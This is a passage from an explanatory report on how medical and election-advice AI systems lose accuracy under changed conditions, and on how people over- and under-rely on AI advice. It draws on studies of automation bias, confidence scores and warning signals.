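The alerts remain a burden because staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, who made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases in each system.

Local retraining will also partly reproduce the local doctors' blind spots when the labels depend on their decisions. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected counted as healthy. This is another case of selective labels. The evidence still favours the newer version, and Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used it. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

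### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Google trained a model to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports on the model's use in 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected images that fell below a quality standard, which Google had set using better images than these clinics could easily take. Nurses often worked in rooms they could not fully darken, and 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months were rejected.

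Rejecting an image is safer than wrongly clearing a patient, but it meant nurses had to send patients to a specialist elsewhere, sometimes when the nurses themselves could see nothing wrong in the image. A test that scored only the accepted images would not have revealed this problem.

A follow-up study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), reported more favourable results from 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system found 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight and cleared 95.4% of the other patients. Retina specialists who reviewed the images found 84.8% and cleared 95.5%. The model could therefore recognise disease well in Thai patients. But this study measured accuracy rather than counting rejected pictures as the earlier one did, so it does not show that the pictures had improved.

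### Exam questions with altered options

The cases in a language model's training data are hard to list, so researchers often create a shift themselves by changing questions that the model answers well and asking them again.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical exam dataset, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models tested did worse on the altered versions of those 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got 18 to 25 fewer right.

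Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The results fit that explanation, but the altered questions are also harder because a candidate who picks "none" has to confidently reject every other option, and one of them may be a reasonable second choice. No physicians took the altered test for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy, though with only 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's loss could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

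Patients don't supply a list of answer options. When *Green Shielding* (2026) hid the options from GPT-4.1-mini, the model's accuracy fell by 22.2% on 949 MedQA questions. Accuracy fell by only 3.9% on 921 questions from the harder MedXpertQA, probably because the model had got fewer of those right to begin with.

Even reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma, an open Google model with extra medical training, on 4,183 exam questions. Shuffling the options changed the model's answer 59.1% of the time and cut its accuracy by up to 27.4 percentage points. Two common methods for improving a model's answers also reduced accuracy, by 5.7% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and by 11.9% when they put worked examples in the prompt.

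Large general-purpose models seem steadier. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which GPT-4's score fell by only about 2.8% when the answer options were reordered. Irrelevant sentences lowered the scores of two small models by 20% and 38%, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected. The models differ in both size and breadth of training data, so the tests don't show which made the larger ones steadier.

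### Patients' own words

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients wrote without changing the medical facts. They used just over 200 messages, some attached to GPT-4-generated summaries of cancer patients and some from an online forum, and made nine altered copies of each. Some copies had typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks. Others swapped the patient's gender or made the language more dramatic or more hesitant. The researchers then asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed a resource such as a laboratory test.

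The table shows how advice about managing at home changed, in percentage points relative to the unaltered messages and averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Any change in the advice | Change towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Swapped gender | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |

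MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to stay at home, but in the paper it covers, that figure includes changes in either direction, and the shift towards less care was smaller. The shift is still worrying because dramatic language raised the rate of advice that wrongly withheld care by 5.9 points. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

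A small Llama model rewrote the messages in dramatic or hesitant language and made them somewhat longer, so some of those rewrites may have changed more than the tone. This concern does not apply to the typing errors and exclamation marks, which a simple program inserted. The models are also old.

Doctors also react to tone, so models should be compared with them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) presented altered cases to both clinicians and models, and the models changed their treatment recommendations more often than the clinicians did when only gender cues or style differed. Gourabathina told MIT News that medical training data are usually "cleaned and structured" and don't reflect real patients well. Curation may be part of the cause, because a filter that keeps only well-written text removes the way many frightened or hurried people write.

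### Misleading details and newer models

Patients also mention misleading details, such as their own diagnosis. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) added such details to Chinese diagnostic cases in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance*. Software picked a disease that resembles the true one and worked it into the question as a self-diagnosis, a distracting medical history, outside noise or a misplaced symptom. It then reworded the question to sound like a particular kind of patient. In one example, someone with high blood pressure and headaches suspects a bump on the kidney and asks for medicine. A second program checked each case and sent faulty ones back for revision.

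The accuracy scores below average how often the right diagnosis came first, in the top three and in the top five.

| Model | Existing test cases | Rewritten cases | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 67.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 64.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8% | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.6% | 63.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3% | 61.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 57.9% | 14.7% |

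GPT-5 was the most accurate on both sets. It lost modestly less accuracy than GPT-4o, but the cheaper GPT-4o-mini lost slightly less than either. Newer models also do extremely well on unaltered exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 Japanese licensing questions correctly. Scores that high leave little room to distinguish between models, and they don't predict how much accuracy a model will lose on misleading cases.

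MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with further medical training, so comparing those two rows mostly shows the effect of that training. It raised diagnostic accuracy by about one point on both sets but left the relative loss almost unchanged, so the model was no harder to mislead.

Rewording questions usually did little harm. When Zhang and colleagues used an older method that mostly rephrases questions, GPT-5's score rose by 0.7%. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) similarly reports that one form of rewording had little average effect on the four models tested, although in one case renaming some medical tests led two of them to change a correct answer about a patient with lupus and a blood clot. Adding false claims did more harm. For example, all four models correctly classified a tweet as favourable to a vaccine, but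 reversed their answer after the researchers added a false claim about how well the vaccine worked.

### Voting rules

Election rules differ between American states and often change between elections, so they are a good test of whether AI advice is current and fits the voter's state. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports one such test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit entered common Google searches, word for word, into seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

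NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) included the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's point is reasonable and applies to other tests too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) warn that the developer interfaces they used for five of the models may lack the safeguards in consumer apps. But GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voters' questions in English through such an interface, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for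 64%. Using a developer interface therefore doesn't by itself make answers bad, though some companies may rely more than others on safeguards in their consumer apps.

Although all six models could search the web, 6% of their English answers to these questions were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate and 16% left out something a voter needed. A fifth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers relied on past elections, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. Search helps only if it finds the current page and the model uses that page over older material, and official sites may themselves be slow to update. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between the kinds of source a model cited and its accuracy.

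Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that factual errors fell from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI in late 2025 to none in a second round in early 2026, although many answers were incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained a factual error. Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. States United asked about routine matters such as registration and polling places, whereas the Institute for Strategic Dialogue deliberately picked ten states with recent changes, lawsuits or disputes, so its figures apply better to voters in those states than to voters in general.

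Answers were much worse when the question was in Spanish, even though the law was the same. Across the six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, so a voter who reads no English would struggle to check whether the deadline had changed.

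## How people act on right and wrong advice

A voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot can still check it elsewhere, and a doctor can still reject a wrong diagnosis. The harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice therefore depend partly on the person who receives it.

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss things because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission). People also reject correct advice, which researchers call underreliance.

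### The accuracy of a person with advice

If *a* is the system's accuracy, a person who uses it will be right this often:

joint accuracy = *a* × (success when the advice is right) + (1 − *a*) × (success when the advice is wrong)

"Success" means the person's final decision is correct. In an invented example, a doctor is right in 75% of cases without advice. With advice from an AI system, the doctor is right in 97% of the cases where the system is right and 25% of the cases where it is wrong.

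| System's accuracy | Doctor alone | Doctor with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 68.2% |
| 69.4% | 75% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 75% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 75% | 89.8% |
| 95% | 75% | 93.4% |

Advice helps this doctor only if the system is right more than about 69% of the time. A hospital that bought the system when it was 90% accurate would gain almost 15 percentage points. If newer patients or a newer scanner then cut its accuracy to 60%, the hospital would lose 7 points, even though its doctors treated the advice as before.

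When the system's accuracy is above about 89%, the doctor with advice does slightly worse than the system alone. For example, a system with 95% accuracy is wrong in 100 of 2,000 cases. The doctor decides correctly in 25 of those 100 cases but goes wrong in 57 of the 1,900 where the system is right, and so makes 132 errors in total. A person can do better than an accurate system only by overruling it rarely and nearly always with good reason.

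### Experiments with planted errors

An accurate system makes too few mistakes for researchers to learn much about how people respond to wrong advice, so many experiments add mistakes deliberately. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all ten practice mammograms, which may have built trust, and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

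The table's middle columns give the radiologists' results. The last two columns apply the formula to those results, for a system as poor as this one and for a much better one.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Joint accuracy if 70% of suggestions are right | Joint accuracy if 95% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
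| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Wrong suggestions greatly hurt people's performance at every level of experience. The last column may be too optimistic, though, because people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them and then do worse when the advice is wrong.

Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged without one. They rated about a fifth of mammograms incorrectly even when the suggested category was right, so they would probably have made some of their mistakes on the 12 anyway.

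Doctors who know how AI fails might be less likely to follow its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each of the study's two groups consulted them.

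Half the physicians received the six recommendations as GPT-4o wrote them. The other half received versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice.

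Only half the cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. This figure includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of the right advice that the other group had for the same cases. The two can't be separated because the trial had no group without AI. The benefit of right advice may be large. In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 physicians scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% without it, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi is a professor.

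Doctors might also learn to distrust a bad system once they see what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments, one with 105 doctors and one with 118. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and 30 as having low sensitivity, but both groups responded identically to the treatment. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

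| | Effective treatment, "high" label | Effective treatment, "low" label | Useless treatment, "high" label | Useless treatment, "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients the doctors treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| True effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors' final estimate | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

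With the effective treatment, the false label would have led to about five fewer recoveries in every 30 among patients in the "low" group, because doctors treated fewer of them. With the useless treatment, doctors came to believe that it worked, and that it worked better for the "high" group.

The doctors' own choices made it harder to see that the labels were wrong. In the experiment with the useless treatment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "high" patients, of whom 16 recovered, but only 11 of the "low" patients, of whom eight recovered. Someone who counted recoveries after treatment would conclude that the labels were right. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but had left only about seven "high" patients untreated. A clinic that tests only people who look ill limits its evidence in a similar way.

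Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been sensible at first, because the doctors had no other evidence and didn't know whether anyone had tested the system. That defence is weaker for the estimates the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. No group saw patients without labels, so the experiments don't show how much of the belief in the useless treatment came from the AI. People often credit a treatment that does nothing when most patients recover anyway. The gap of about 20 points between the two labels is better evidence of the AI's influence.

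### Errors that nobody planted

The advice presented as AI output was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms, and half of the written diagnoses in the altered set contained an error. None of the patient labels were useful. Studies of working systems, which make fewer mistakes or at least ones that arise naturally, have more favourable results.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that gave the correct main diagnosis for 95 of 100 ear images. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed the images unaided, then again three months later with the model's predictions on the screen.

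Across the 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, clinicians switched from wrong to right 384 times and from right to wrong 46 times. In 33 of those 46 cases, the model had agreed with the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so the clinician went against correct advice. Only the other 13 could be cases of automation bias.

These results are compatible with the mammography experiment. If a system is right 95% of the time, even clinicians who follow all its mistakes can lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy. The size of the benefit is less certain because everyone worked unaided first, so practice or memory of the images may have contributed to the improvement. The researchers also used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed many of the hard ones.

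*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a simulated trial with harder cases and less clear results. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of these, chosen at random, a GPT-4o assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. After adjustment, one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The doctor's first diagnosis was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

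The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (56.9%). In the other 120 consultations, the researchers ran the assistant without showing doctors its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 (40.4%). Much of the apparent automation bias therefore came from cases that led doctors and the assistant to the same mistake independently.

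After adjustment, showing the wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point fall to a 36.8-point rise, so the result was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a serious effect.

Doctors moved towards right advice by a similar amount. Assuming the main suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 64% of the time when the suggestion was hidden and 82% of the time when it was visible. They seem to have benefited because the assistant was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

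Studies with simulated patients can't show how doctors behave in their own clinics. In a trial with real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's content into their notes.

### Good advice that people ignore

Agarwal and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists the predictions of a model trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, described the results to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. The model alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. But on average, seeing its predictions did not change their accuracy.

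The radiologists' estimates moved towards the model's predictions. They became more accurate when the model was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient did not have a disease, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the model too little weight and treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

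An invented case shows how the second fault can make an estimate worse. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist notices a shadow and raises the estimate to 50%, which multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. The model also outputs 50%, but only because it detected the same shadow, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the model's output as new evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and reach 90%.

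In a separate experiment, Moehring and colleagues gave fact-checkers a model's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the model's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than the model would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even at 95% confidence. This was mainly because they were overconfident in what they already knew. The radiologists, by contrast, judged the value of their own readings fairly well but undervalued the model's.

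Both experiments used models that output a probability, but people can underuse language models too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

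*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) counts both kinds of mistake in seven sets of clinical data. In each study, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the system's advice and gave a final diagnosis. The table applies the joint-accuracy formula to the counts from four of the data sets.

| | Knee scans | Heart tracings | Ulcerative colitis videos | Bowel lesion videos |
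|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 80.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| Doctors alone | 76.3% | 59.3% | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Doctors' success when advice was right | 80.0% | 82.7% | 89.6% | 94.5% |
| Doctors' success when advice was wrong | 66.3% | 28.6% | 62.8% | 41.8% |
| Doctors with advice | 77.3% | 66.4% | 84.2% | 80.2% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans rarely changed their diagnoses when advice contradicted them. They followed wrong advice only 9% of the time when their own diagnosis was correct, and rejected right advice 84% of the time when their diagnosis was mistaken. The specialists who watched the bowel lesion videos were more open to advice. When advice contradicted them, they followed 36% of the wrong advice and rejected 23% of the right advice, and their accuracy improved more overall.

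In six of the seven datasets, all but the bowel lesion videos, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice more often than they gave up a right one for wrong advice. Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice may have made them more likely to keep it, since people can become attached to an answer they have already given. Five of the seven studies, including those in the first three columns of the table, also used simulated systems.

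In the bowel lesion study, the videos the system got wrong were also harder for people, so the specialists' low success rate on them wasn't entirely due to the wrong advice. Without help, the specialists were right about only 52% of these videos, compared with 86% of those the system got right. The wrong advice lowered their success on the harder videos from 52% to 42%.

### Whether people and AI do better together

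Campagner and colleagues also worked out when a person with advice will beat both the person alone and the system alone. If the final decision always keeps a diagnosis on which the two agree, the system must correct more mistakes than it introduces for the advised person to beat the person alone, and the person must overrule the system rightly more often than wrongly to beat the system alone. Doctors with advice beat both in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the system corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but doctors overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.

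The wider literature has the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and people with AI. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

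People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger when people had to choose between set options (*g* = −0.27), as they usually do in decision support. When people created something, such as text or images, the combination did a little better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), though this could be chance.

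The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell well short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for two tasks:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
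| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can tell when a suggestion is wrong. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for overruling a system that is right 73% of the time.

Most of those experiments predate widespread use of language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Better technology has not yet closed this second gap, although that comparison uses only 171 of the results because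 few experiments tested the AI alone.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The close match with the earlier, conventional review makes a serious error in the averages less likely. But the averages cover such varied tasks and measures that they can't predict the result for a particular hospital or law firm.

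Even when people using AI do worse than the AI alone, the law or professional ethics may require a person to make the decision. In such cases it matters more how they compare with people working without AI, and on average those using AI do better. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision. This is only an association, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

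### Expertise, workload and explanations

Experience protects people from wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar difference among nine readers of brain scans. When an AI system falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

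The same independence can make experts reject good advice. In the ear study, professors accepted the model's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it contradicted their own, compared with 84% for senior residents. Without the model, the professors were much more accurate than the senior residents (78.7% compared with 65.0%), but with it they were less accurate (89.7% compared with 93.8%). When junior residents rejected the model's advice, they were right only 17% of the time. The study had only three professors, so the comparison is weak, but it fits the formula, because an accurate system gives experts few mistakes to catch and many chances to overrule correct advice.

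Studies disagree on whether AI helps experts or non-experts more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies in which AI helped both groups about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more.

Doctors under time pressure rely more on an AI system's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a break of at least two weeks, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The system improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the system. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it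 made the resulting errors larger because experts in a hurry moved further towards the system's figure.

In the simulated consultations, the assistant seemed to help less when a doctor had seen many patients in the previous two hours, but this could have been chance. The assistant also appeared to help with the hardest cases (a gain of 44 percentage points) and do harm with the easiest (a loss of 8 points). These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers classified a case as hard if unassisted doctors had failed it. Some of these were ordinary cases on which those doctors had been unlucky, and other doctors would have done better on them even without the assistant.

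Explanations help people tell good advice from bad only if they are less convincing when the advice is wrong, and language models can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. Of the 13 studies that measured performance in the review by Jackson and colleagues, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

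The two large analyses also differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance when people learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. People may need to see a system's explanations fail a few times before they can recognise a bad one.

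The doctors who saw the falsely labelled patients also received feedback after every decision, but it did not help them. They could learn little from a recovery, because the patient might have recovered anyway. In many experiments, participants see the correct answer and so know immediately whether the AI was right. Much of the feedback doctors get in practice is more like seeing a single patient recover.

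## Warnings, confidence scores and abstention

People who rarely learn whether advice was right need another way to tell good advice from bad. The system can show a confidence score, its interface can flag doubtful cases or require users to decide before seeing the advice, or the system can give no answer. All of these depend on a signal that separates right advice from wrong, and on people responding sensibly to it.

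### Confidence scores

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The suggestions came from a script that was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people without help got about 26% right.

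The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence for a right suggestion or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, and the other five suggestions had medium confidence. Between first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when labels were helpful and by 2 points when they were misleading. The abstract has these percentage-point gains as "+20%" and "+2%".

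Misleading confidence labels led people to accept wrong suggestions labeled high-confidence and, more often, to reject correct ones labeled low-confidence. Participants also rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful (2.48 on a four-point scale, against 1.87 for low-confidence ones). A developer who tuned the labels to users' ratings would therefore have a reason to raise the stated confidence.

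Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 18-point gap. The helpful and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues also call a case "miscalibrated" whenever a confident suggestion is wrong, but even a perfectly calibrated system makes some confident mistakes. Training a model to be calibrated would therefore make such cases rarer without eliminating them.

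### Accuracy on similar cases

A confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right about one case. An interface can instead show how often the model was right on similar past cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 272 participants, who judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right 80% of the time. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's successes and mistakes to sort the people in the census data into groups. The interface showed the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly.

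| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a notice that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. A general notice about accuracy did not help people decide which predictions to doubt.

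The researchers chose the main task's eight wrong predictions so that the signal was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The next table shows how much each signal multiplied the odds that a participant followed the AI, compared with participants who saw only the prediction.

| Type of prediction | Confidence | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
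| Wrong, with a low signal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, with a high signal | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Across all eight wrong predictions, neither signal significantly changed how often people followed the AI. The improvement came mainly from people accepting more of the right predictions. Accuracy on similar cases looks slightly safer than confidence when the signal is misleading, but the difference between the two groups was not significant.

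Citations can also work as a confidence signal. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a cited source seemed to support the model's answer, physicians adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when none did. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when a source seemed to support it, compared with 92% when none did. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

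### A traffic light for each case

After finding that trained physicians still followed errors planted in GPT-4o's output, Qazi's team tested a remedy. In Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

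Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three models each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

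Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy notice and the light together. The income experiment suggests that the light accounted for most of the improvement, though that task was very different.

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so the light included only two outside opinions. The trial also used errors that people had inserted. A model can often spot an error that it would not have made, but all three models may make the same error when it arises naturally.

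### When the checking models share an error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

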